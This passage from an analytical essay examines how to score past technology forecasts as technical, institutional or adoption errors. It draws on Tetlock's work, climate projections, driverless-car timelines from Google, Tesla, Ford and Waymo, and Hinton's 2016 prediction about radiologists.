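| The test was unfair, for instance because the conditions were not met | "I was assuming that the city would allow it." |
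| An unlikely shock from outside intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the recession." |
| It was a close call | "Two more votes on the council and it would have opened." |
| Only the timing was off | "It did open, just a bit later." |
| The future is hopelessly unpredictable | "You can't forecast politics." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better that the city prepared too early than too late." |
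| It was bad luck | "I said 80%, and the other 20% happened." |

Any of these defences can be true. When a good forecaster gives events an 80% chance, one in five should fail to happen. But Tetlock found that experts used the defences selectively. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that many experts called their own misses near misses, but almost none said the same of rivals whose predictions had failed. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had.

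The defences also affected how much people learned. Tetlock placed his experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. He used Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for updating beliefs on evidence, to calculate how much each expert should have revised their beliefs after a surprise. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs made 19% of that revision and foxes 59%. When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs made 80% of it, according to LeCompte. Hedgehogs took success as evidence for their views but mostly explained failure away, and they relied on the defences more than foxes did.

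The defence "I was right about the technology" combines several of these defences. The forecaster treats the institutional assumption as a condition that was not met, and often treats the machine's late arrival as a matter of timing. This defence appeals to engineers and company founders because it places the mistake outside their field. It's also hard to refute, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the regulator had said yes. In the taxi example, the forecaster could correctly point out that the city took two years longer than expected. But the cars were five years late, so there would have been no service until 2024 even if the law had been in place on time.

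Forecasters who expected too little of the technology can also mistake an institutional barrier for a technical failure. Someone who predicted in 2015 that self-driving cars would never work might cite their absence from a city's streets in 2023 as proof, even though the city had not allowed them. The forecaster would be right about the outcome but might be wrong about the reason.

Coders can guard against hindsight bias by deciding some things before they look up what happened, most importantly what would count as the capability. They should base this definition on what the forecaster wrote at the time and keep to it even if it makes the forecast look worse. If the text allows two readings, they can code both and report how much the result depends on the choice. Forecasters' later explanations can help coders find evidence, but they shouldn't change how coders define the claim.

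A second coder should then classify the same forecasts without seeing the first coder's answers and, if possible, without knowing who made the forecasts. The rate of agreement shows whether the categories are clear enough to use, but it has to be corrected for chance. Suppose the coders agree on 80% of cases, and each labels 70% of cases technical and 30% institutional. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Their agreement beyond chance is therefore 22 of a possible 42 percentage points, or about half.

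The coders also need a stated tolerance for how early or late an event can be before the forecast counts as wrong. A tolerance of one year is generous for a forecast made one year ahead and strict for one made thirty years ahead, so it may be fairer to set the tolerance as a fraction of the time between the forecast and its target date. With a tolerance of 20%, the 2015 taxi forecast would have had one year's grace, and the service arrived three years after that. The same tolerance should apply to optimists and pessimists. Generous allowances tend to help whoever has missed most. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, the hedgehogs gained on the foxes, but only implausibly large credits closed the gap.

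### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Sometimes "the conditions were not met" is a fair answer. If a forecaster wrote in 2015 that driverless taxis would run by 2020 provided that the city permitted them by then, and the city did not, the forecast was never tested. The coder should count it as neither right nor wrong and report how many forecasts were excluded for this reason.

A forecast counts as conditional only if it originally stated the condition. An unstated assumption is part of the claim, so if the assumption fails, the forecast fails too. The taxi forecaster in the worked example named a year for permission and a year for the service, without an "if", so the missing law is an institutional error. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* covers studies of how experts reacted when events appeared to confirm or refute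 their conditional forecasts. Some forecasts, like RethinkX's about the ten years after regulatory approval, can be read as conditional or unconditional, and the coder has to report the result for both readings.

Forecasting sites avoid the problem by asking in advance for a forecast under each condition. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives the example of whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Users put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and at 44% if it did not. Once the outcome for Bing is known, Metaculus scores only the forecast for that outcome.

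Scoring a conditional forecast on the branch that occurred is a sound way to reward honesty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. One such rule is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that a proper rule stays proper when it scores conditional forecasts this way. The theorem holds for forecasts that don't affect the outcome, unlike a warning that frightens a government into passing a law, which helps decide which branch occurs.

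A good score on one branch of a conditional forecast is no evidence about the other. Suppose the taxi forecaster had given an 80% chance of service by 2020 with permission and a 5% chance without it. If the city refused and no service opened, the squared error on the 5% forecast would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which is almost perfect. But a forbidden service would probably not open anyway, and the 80% forecast, which contains the claim about the cars, would remain untested. If regulators permit only cars that have done well in trials, forecasts that assume permission are tested only where the technology is already good, so the forecaster's record will look better than it should.

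Climate scientists have gone further and scored forecasts that assumed partly wrong conditions. A climate model's projection of warming depends on its physics and on an assumption about future emissions, which depend on governments, firms and households. Even a model with perfect physics would miss if it assumed the wrong emissions, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate points out. Some old models assumed far more carbon dioxide in 2020 than there was. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compared 17 old projections with observations. On temperature alone, 10 were consistent. When the paper instead compared the warming for a given change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other factors trap, 14 were consistent.

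Under the second measure, five projections changed from inconsistent to consistent, and one, from 1970, did the reverse. Several 1970s models projected too much warming for a given forcing because they did not account for the time oceans take to heat up. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so their projected temperatures were about right.

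Correcting climate projections for the difference between assumed and actual forcing is close to saying "right about the physics, wrong about the people", but it is much better founded. The scientists had published their assumptions about carbon dioxide along with their projections, and the relation between forcing and warming is nearly a straight line, so others could make the correction. AI forecasts seldom come with published assumptions or such a simple relation. Even for climate, the correction has limits. One projection from 1988 assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000, which was so far from what happened that Hausfather and colleagues attribute its poor result to a limit of their measure.

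Every year, government budget forecasters have to decide which surprises to count as their own errors. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects revenue and spending on the assumption that current law continues. When it checks its accuracy, it adjusts the projections for laws passed since, but it counts most unforeseen decisions by the administration as its own errors because their effects can be hard to isolate. For the 2025 fiscal year, CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection of revenue was 6% too low. President Trump's administration had raised tariffs, and customs duties came to $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion. Without customs duties, the error was 4%. CBO published both figures but followed its usual convention in using 6% as the main one, and noted that excluding customs duties does not account for the tariffs' indirect effects on other taxes.

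## Forecasts of driverless cars

Driverless cars suit this procedure well because many of the forecasts about them have had time to come true or fail. Companies predicted the years in which the cars would arrive, regulators dated the permits, and members of the public have been able to hail one in Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020.

Forecasters usually describe driverless cars using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0, a person does all the driving. A level 1 car helps with steering or speed and a level 2 car with both, but the driver must watch the road constantly. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person must take over when prompted. A level 4 car never needs anyone to take over, but works only within limits, such as one mapped city or fair weather. A level 5 car would have no such limits. Brooks (2026)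 noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company claimed to have one at the start of 2026. A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" could mean a level 3 car on a motorway or a level 5 car anywhere, so the coder must first work out which level the forecast refers to.

### Sixty-seven timelines

In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues gathered forecasts about driverless passenger cars in the United States or worldwide. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles published between January 1990 and September 2022, and a fourth for transport research reports. The searches returned 2,421 items. The researchers read 633 of them in full and found forecasts in 100. Most of these 100 repeated forecasts from other sources, so the researchers followed the citations back to the originals and ended up with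 67 timelines from 43 sources.

The review sorted the timelines by what they predicted. "Technological capability" meant the technology was ready, "commercial availability" meant consumers could buy or use it, and "market share" meant driverless cars' share of vehicles, travel or sales by a given year. Commercial availability combines permission with a company's decision to sell, so the review has no separate forecasts of permission.

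The researchers collected the companies' own forecasts from news articles and press releases published since 2010. There were too many to search systematically, so they covered the major companies and warned that the result might be biased. They listed 36 forecasts and marked 23 as missed. No company had met a deployment date that fell due by September 2022. Two of the 23 forecasts had until the end of that year, but Ford, which had made one of them, gave up in October.

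The companies were more optimistic, with a median forecast of four years ahead, against six years for the articles and reports, which came mostly from research organisations and government agencies. The company median was 4.5 years for cars sold to private owners (20 forecasts), 3.5 years for taxis and deliveries (10) and 1.5 years for the technology alone (6). Tesla made four of those six technology forecasts, so the last figure mostly reflects one company. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the forecasts differed because companies had money at stake, while outsiders lacked recent data and extrapolated from earlier technologies.

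A check made in 2022 can identify very few forecasts whose predicted dates were too late. In 2015 Uber forecast a driverless fleet for 2030. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020, but since 2025 its customers in Austin and Atlanta have sometimes been given a driverless Waymo through the Uber app. On a generous reading that counts Waymo's cars as Uber's fleet, the forecast came true five years early.

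### Did forecasters leave time for institutions?

In the articles and reports, the median forecast was 5.5 years to capability and 6 years to commercial availability. That seems to leave only six months for laws, permits, insurance and manufacturing. Earlier forecasters apparently allowed more time. Between 1967 and 1997, engineers and officials writing about automated highways, where equipment in the road would help guide the cars, expected the technology within about ten years but a public service only after 24 to 35.

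The figures for each level don't support the simple conclusion that recent forecasters forgot about institutions, although the comparison suggests it. The table gives the median number of years ahead, with the number of forecasts in brackets, and uses the earliest year where a source gave a range.

| Level | Technology ready | Available to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 (1) | 5 (3) |
| 4 | 6.5 (2) | 5 (7) |
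| "4 or 5" | 4 (2) | 4 (9) |
| 5 | 6 (3) | 13 (8) |
| All of the above | 5.5 (8) | 6 (27) |
| Automated highways | 7.5 (4) | 29.5 (2) |

The forecasts for levels 3 and 4 appear to put consumer sales before the technology was ready. No single forecaster could believe that, so the dates for sales and for the technology must come from different people. Agrawal and colleagues think forecasters who dated only the technology were more cautious and avoided naming a year for sales, while those who dated only sales may have been too optimistic. At level 5 the two dates are seven years apart. The overall gap of six months comes from pooling these different groups, and it is based on only eight forecasts for the technology.

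The automated-highway figures have the same weakness. The six forecasts came from six different sources, and none gave dates for both steps. Automated highways also needed governments to rebuild roads, and a forecaster would naturally allow decades for that, whatever they thought of regulators.

Forecasts that date both the technology and the services using it show how much time the forecaster allowed for institutions to adapt. In 2016 Carlos Ghosn, then head of the carmakers Renault and Nissan, said that self-driving technology would be ready by 2020 and fully driverless technology by 2025. A year later Renault-Nissan and Microsoft gave the same two years for taxi services using the two technologies. Tesla said in 2019 that its software would be "feature-complete" by the end of that year and that robotaxis would follow in 2020. Renault-Nissan and Tesla therefore left almost no time for institutions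 to adapt.

Leaving little time for regulatory approval was not necessarily a mistake in every state. In California, Waymo and Cruise applied in 2021 to charge passengers for rides, and both had permission by 2022. A year was roughly enough in a state that was willing to allow the service. Companies that left so little time were assuming that the states they needed would be willing.

### Five forecasts through the procedure

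Google forecast in 2012 that self-driving cars would be commercially available before 2017, according to Agrawal and colleagues, who class this as a forecast about cars for private owners. Google gave its first driverless ride in Austin in 2015, but its self-driving project, renamed Waymo in 2016, did not open a driverless taxi service until 2020, in Phoenix and at first only for selected members. Waymo still runs taxis and does not sell cars, so Google was also wrong about the form the technology would take. A car that worked by 2016 could have gone on the road somewhere in the United States, so legal permission was not the limiting factor. Nevada was letting Google test on its roads in 2012, with two people in the car, and Michigan passed a comprehensive law on self-driving cars in 2016.

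Two years later Chris Urmson, who led the Google project, predicted that his son would never need a driving licence, because self-driving cars would be ubiquitous by the time the boy was old enough in 2019. For that to happen, nearly every state would have had to permit the cars, and millions would have had to be on the road. Americans could not have replaced that many cars in five years even if Google's had been ready in 2014. Urmson was too optimistic about the technology, the institutions and the pace of adoption. By 2019 he was running another self-driving company, Aurora, and expected perhaps thousands of self-driving cars on the road by 2024. That forecast was much closer, since Waymo alone had 1,500 by May 2025.

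In 2017 Ford and its software partner Argo AI forecast that level 4 cars for ride-hailing would be in production in 2021. That year they were preparing rides in Miami and Austin with a safety driver at the wheel. Ford closed the project in October 2022 at a cost of $2.7 billion. Florida was one of the first states to pass a law on automated vehicles, and Waymo later opened a driverless service in Austin, so the rules in those cities did not cause the failure. The error was technical, though it may also have been partly an adoption error, because a richer or more patient company might have kept paying until the car worked.

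Tesla's 2019 promise of robotaxis in 2020 is the simplest case. Musk had assumed that at least one state would allow them, and Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla started a service in Austin only in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October 2025 Musk said it would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, and in November he said the fleet would double, to 60 cars by Brooks's calculation. The first rides without a monitor in the car came in January 2026, months before the whole fleet appeared to operate without them, so the technical error was more than five years. Musk was also wrong about who would supply the cars, which were supposed to come from Tesla owners.

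On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that before 2032 no big American city would have robotaxis that let passengers choose where to be picked up and dropped off, even within one part of the city. In his January 2025 scorecard, he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He put the forecast in a new category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking it wrong. The category is for cases where a technology seems to have arrived but people are secretly helping it.

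| Forecast | Binding condition | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: self-driving cars on the market before 2017 | Capability | Technical, at least four years too early, and wrong about form |
| Urmson, 2014: self-driving cars everywhere by 2019 | Adoption, still unmet | Technical, institutional and adoption, all too early |
| Ford, 2017: level 4 taxis in production in 2021 | Capability, never met | Technical, too early |
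| Tesla, 2019: robotaxis in 2020 | Capability | Technical, more than five years too early |
| Brooks, 2018: no general driverless taxi service before 2032 | Capability | Technical, eight years too late if remote help is allowed; otherwise still open |

Institutions alone did not cause any of these misses. But these five forecasts are famous, so they cannot show how common technical errors were. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. The target dates for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his count none of the 18 had come true.

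### Does remote help disqualify Waymo?

When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't handle, it can ask a person in a control centre what to do. Brooks argues that this falls short of level 4, which by definition needs no human to take over. The companies do not publish how often their cars ask. Brooks writes, without giving a source, that people believe it happens every few miles. He points to a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when stopped Waymos blocked many junctions. Waymo explained that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

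Those who call these cars driverless can appeal to SAE's definitions. The 2021 revision distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes, from remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice while the car drives itself. A car that receives only remote assistance can still be level 4. Brooks accepts that the helpers give high-level commands and do not drive the car, so much of the dispute is about the word "driverless".

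His economic argument is stronger. Part of the appeal of a robotaxi is saving the driver's wages, and a service that needs many helpers saves less. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. If robotaxis often need human help, a forecast that they would be cheap could therefore be wrong even if a forecast that they would operate was right.

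The coder has to apply the same definition to everyone. If the definition allows remote advice, Brooks was eight years too pessimistic and Google was about four years too optimistic about driverless rides. If it doesn't, Brooks has not been wrong so far, and nobody has yet built what Google forecast. I think the looser definition fits Brooks's forecast better, because he compared the service with what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis offered, and passengers in San Francisco can now get a similar ride with nobody in the front seat. Brooks does have a point that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

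### Laws, permits and the end of Cruise

California, Florida, Michigan, Nevada and the District of Columbia were the first to pass laws on automated vehicles, and by July 2022 all but seven states had a law or an executive order on them. Many of these did little more than set up a committee. Only 19 states had laws on testing. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from this that more than half of states allowed no testing, but their own history of the subject contradicts them. Google was testing legally in California in 2010, before the state had a testing law, because a safety driver sat in the car.

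Up to September 2022, performance held driverless cars back more than politics did. Agrawal and colleagues also judge the lack of consistent rules to be the most critical barrier to deployment, and they report that many people in the car industry agree. If that were right, driverless cars would have spread in the willing states while the others waited. But by September 2022 Arizona had a small service, and Florida had none despite having one of the oldest driverless-car laws.

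Congress achieved less than the states. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have set national rules and let manufacturers put many more cars without standard controls on the road. The Senate never voted on its own version, mainly because senators disagreed about safety rules and customers' right to sue. The cars' performance also played a part, as an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while the Senate bill was pending. The lack of a federal law did little to delay driverless taxis, which states can permit on their own. It may matter more for cars sold to private owners, which Agrawal and colleagues think could need federal rules.

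Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there, and a Cruise car then dragged the injured person for several metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits that month. Brooks writes that Cruise was "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems. General Motors stopped the service in late 2023 and closed it permanently in December 2024. The service ended because of the cars' performance and the company's conduct. Waymo continued to operate in the same city under the same regulator, which suggests that the state had not simply turned against driverless cars.

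### Where Waymo runs, and how safely

Waymo counted 13 operating areas in November 2026, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gave 14 cities in September, after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gave 15 metropolitan areas. Brooks had expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026. His 2018 forecast that services like Waymo's would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 still looks likely to hold, because Waymo would have to more than triple its coverage in 2027.

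The forecasts of market share look much worse. In most of the forecasts that Agrawal and colleagues collected, automated vehicles make up 10% to 25% of all US vehicles by 2030. Brooks puts the number of cars in the country at about 260 million, so 10% would be 26 million. By comparison, Waymo's June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

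Waymo produces these figures itself, but it takes the crashes from reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can check them. Quartz (2026) reported that the research has been peer reviewed but that analysts still see limits in it, including that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so an average driver would cause only about three deaths over Waymo's distance.

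### New York and Massachusetts say no

Given this record, a refusal to allow driverless cars is more likely to be political. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis in parts of the state outside New York City, according to *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (IT之家, 2026), which cites TechCrunch. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) blames the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions for keeping the cars out of the city. In June, *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026) predicted no service there for some time.

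Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026 but did not get everything they wanted (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). An Uber-backed group campaigning about insurance reported $12.7 million in lobbying, so driverless cars probably accounted for a small part of the total. In September, a new Waymo-backed group with several former officials among its members began to argue for driverless cars on grounds of traffic safety (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

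Massachusetts followed a similar course. Governor Maura Healey's administration dropped its driverless-car proposal in November 2026 after labour leaders objected (Bennett 2026). Unions fear for drivers' jobs. Politics was the main cause in both states.

The counterfactual test is a little less certain for New York City. Waymo would probably have opened there if the state had agreed, since it opened in city after city that summer. But Brooks noted in January that Waymo had made no promises about places with regular heavy snow, and Waymo's public service in Denver, which began in September, has not yet run through a whole winter.

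These refusals may help a forecast that Brooks made in 2018 come true. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate on all the streets of Greenwich Village in New York, or of Cambridgeport in Massachusetts, before 2035, unless the authorities first banned parking and human drivers there. If politicians keep the cars out, the forecast may hold without any test of whether the cars could handle those streets. He also made an institutional forecast, that a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031 to make room for driverless ones. New York City has so far restricted driverless cars instead.

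### California's freeway ban

California has been among the more welcoming states. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory on 21 November 2025, according to a map on file with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The commission must approve passenger service separately, and it did so on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Its decision covered more of the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and added Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. Almost nine months passed between the two approvals, though Waymo's own preparation may have taken up some of that time. A forecast that allowed no time for institutional delays would have been wrong by about that much even in a welcoming state.

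In April 2026, the California DMV tightened safety requirements and enforcement for autonomous vehicles and, in the same package, allowed heavy driverless vehicles for freight and public transport, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo had paused its freeway rides after its cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May. In June the company filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases, and it resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on a San Francisco freeway, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing the traffic, and an officer swerved in front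 of it. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and called them largely isolated. Because nobody crashed, the incidents do not appear in its crash statistics, so a car can have an excellent safety record and still fail at something a regulator reasonably requires. The DMV acted only after an earlier fix had failed, and it asked that the cars reliably detect roadworks and emergency vehicles. A forecast of driverless freeway rides in Los Angeles throughout 2026 would therefore have failed through a technical error, since the cause was the cars' performance.

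Waymo's response supports this. ABC News reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) that the company suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply.

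## Forecasts that AI would replace radiologists and other workers

Driverless cars arrived years later than their makers had promised. Software that read certain medical scans better than doctors came early, but the doctors kept their jobs.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists within five years, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). He allowed that it might take ten, but said there were already plenty of radiologists. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* reports that the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar forecast in 2017.

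Hinton's technical claim was that software would read scans better than a radiologist by the end of 2021, or possibly not until 2026. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on an institutional assumption, that regulators and insurers would let hospitals use the software without a doctor, and an assumption about adoption, that hospitals would want fewer radiologists as a result. Radiologists in the US train for about five years after medical school, so doctors who began training when Hinton gave this advice would have started work around 2021.

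*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, May 2026) reports that Hinton said in 2025 he had been speaking purely about image analysis. That keeps only the part of his forecast that has held up best. It doesn't fit his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, because there would be no reason to stop if hospitals still needed them.

Hospitals still needed radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 Works in Progress article by the researcher Deena Mousa, reports that US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015, but most of that increase was inflation, since US prices rose by more than a third over the same decade. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher pay figure for 2025, $571,000. The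 number of active radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years.

### Why the software did not take over the reading

The technical claim came true four years early, though only on a narrow test. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 radiology models.

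Most radiology AI models look for one finding in one type of image, whereas a radiologist checks a scan for anything that might be wrong. Works in Progress estimates that a hospital would need dozens of these models to cover even a modest part of a radiologist's day, and they would return a list of separate answers. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of US scans.

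Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found one reason in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. Their network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Because pneumonia was far more common at one system than at another, the network could score well partly by recognising the hospital, which was no help elsewhere. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

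Breast screening helps to separate these technical faults from obstacles such as clearance and payment, because an earlier generation of software was both cleared and paid for. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001. Radiologists earned $7 more per mammogram if they used it, and by 2010 they used it for about 74% of US mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

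That software was much weaker than deep learning, so its failure is weak evidence about what newer models can do. Its adoption does show that US medicine can take up a reading aid within about ten years when someone pays for it. In a 2004 trial, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many doctors seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clean, a problem that better software may not remove.

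### Clearance, insurance and payment

The FDA requires makers of software that assists doctors to show that it matches tools already on the market. Makers of software that works alone must also show that it will refuse scans it can't handle, such as blurred ones. The FDA has authorised a few of these autonomous tools. One is IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may examine only adults not already diagnosed with that damage, and must refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor.

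A legal route to autonomous reading existed three years before Hinton's first deadline. Most developers' software was not reliable enough to meet its conditions, so this part of the delay was technical. The rule that developers need a new approval after retraining a model is closer to an institutional barrier, because it can delay the release of a better version to hospitals.

The forecasts' institutional error is clearer in the case of insurance. Diagnostic mistakes account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, and standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The insurer Berkley sells a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once, even if it made fewer mistakes than the average doctor. Works in Progress argues that hospitals can't afford to let software sign reports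 without cover. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, avoided this problem by promising to pay for its program's errors itself.

Some hospital managers think rules are the main reason AI hasn't replaced more radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a reply in AuntMinnie, argues that the case for replacement rests on cost savings and results in breast screening, and that AI is not ready to replace radiologists at any scale. Katz may well be right about some screening, because the models are best at tasks where the reader answers one question about many similar images.

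Medicare payment for diagnostic AI has less bearing on whether AI replaces radiologists than its prominence suggests. In December 2026, the doctor Yusuf Yesil wrote in *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* that hospitals could now bill Medicare when two newly cleared programs check routine chest scans for lung nodules and calcium in the heart's arteries. He called the lack of such payment the main obstacle to diagnostic AI until then. But the payment is for extra analysis of a scan, not for doing without the radiologist.

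### More scans, and work other than reading

Even accurate, legal and insured software might not have reduced the number of radiologists. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists there spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. One reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the remaining 64% included meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists don't do. A typical radiologist probably spends more than 36% of the day reading images.

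Growing demand for scans can absorb the time that software saves. Suppose software halves the time it takes to read a scan, and the rest of a radiologist's work grows in proportion to the number of scans. If reading is 36% of the job, the saving is 18%, and 22% more scans would restore the original workload. If reading is 60% of the job, it would take 43% more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, when US hospitals replaced film with digital images, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60%. At one Vancouver hospital, the change raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans, which build up cross-sections of the body. Results came back sooner, so doctors ordered more scans, and no radiologist lost a job. Other advances also made scanning faster in those years, so digital images don't explain the whole increase in scans.

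Demand for radiologists' work is still growing as the US population ages. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that radiologists can't keep up and that AI has not eased their workload fast enough. The San Francisco Bay Area is also short about 600 of the technologists who operate the scanners, according to Jones's *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026).

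### Which error came first, and what 2026 changed

| Part of the forecast | End of 2021 | December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads scans better than radiologists | True for some single findings | Models interpret whole examinations and draft reports | Technical, too early |
| Hospitals may use it without a doctor | In the US, for eye photographs under strict conditions | Also for normal breast scans in Europe | Institutional, too little resistance expected |
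| Hospitals need fewer radiologists | No | No | Adoption, too early |

The forecasts' first error was technical, since no program in 2021 could do all of a radiologist's reading. Hospitals would still have needed radiologists even if every regulator and insurer had approved the software. The adoption error probably matters most for the advice about training, because rising demand would have kept radiologists busy for years even if the software had arrived on time. Insurers' caution was also enough to prevent replacement, but in 2021 it was holding back software that mostly wasn't ready.

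In September 2025 the best chatbots were still far behind doctors at diagnosing difficult scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 such scans. On the X-rays, qualified radiologists made the right diagnosis 89% of the time, trainees 53% and GPT-5 31%. The chatbots were general-purpose systems and the cases were unusually hard, so the results are weak evidence of how AI performs on routine scans.

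Specialised models have since become broader. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies. It interprets complete examinations, compares a patient's scans over time and writes reports, and it outperformed both general-purpose and specialised medical models at these tasks. Outperforming other models does not show that it outperforms radiologists, however. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another system that drafts reports, notes that most models in the field still handle only chest X-rays or one other type of scan.

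AI that drafts reports may save radiologists more time than AI that detects findings did. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every finding the software marks. By contrast, the radiologist Nina Kottler reported robust efficiency gains from generative AI in a December 2026 interview summarised by Hall (2026) in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*.

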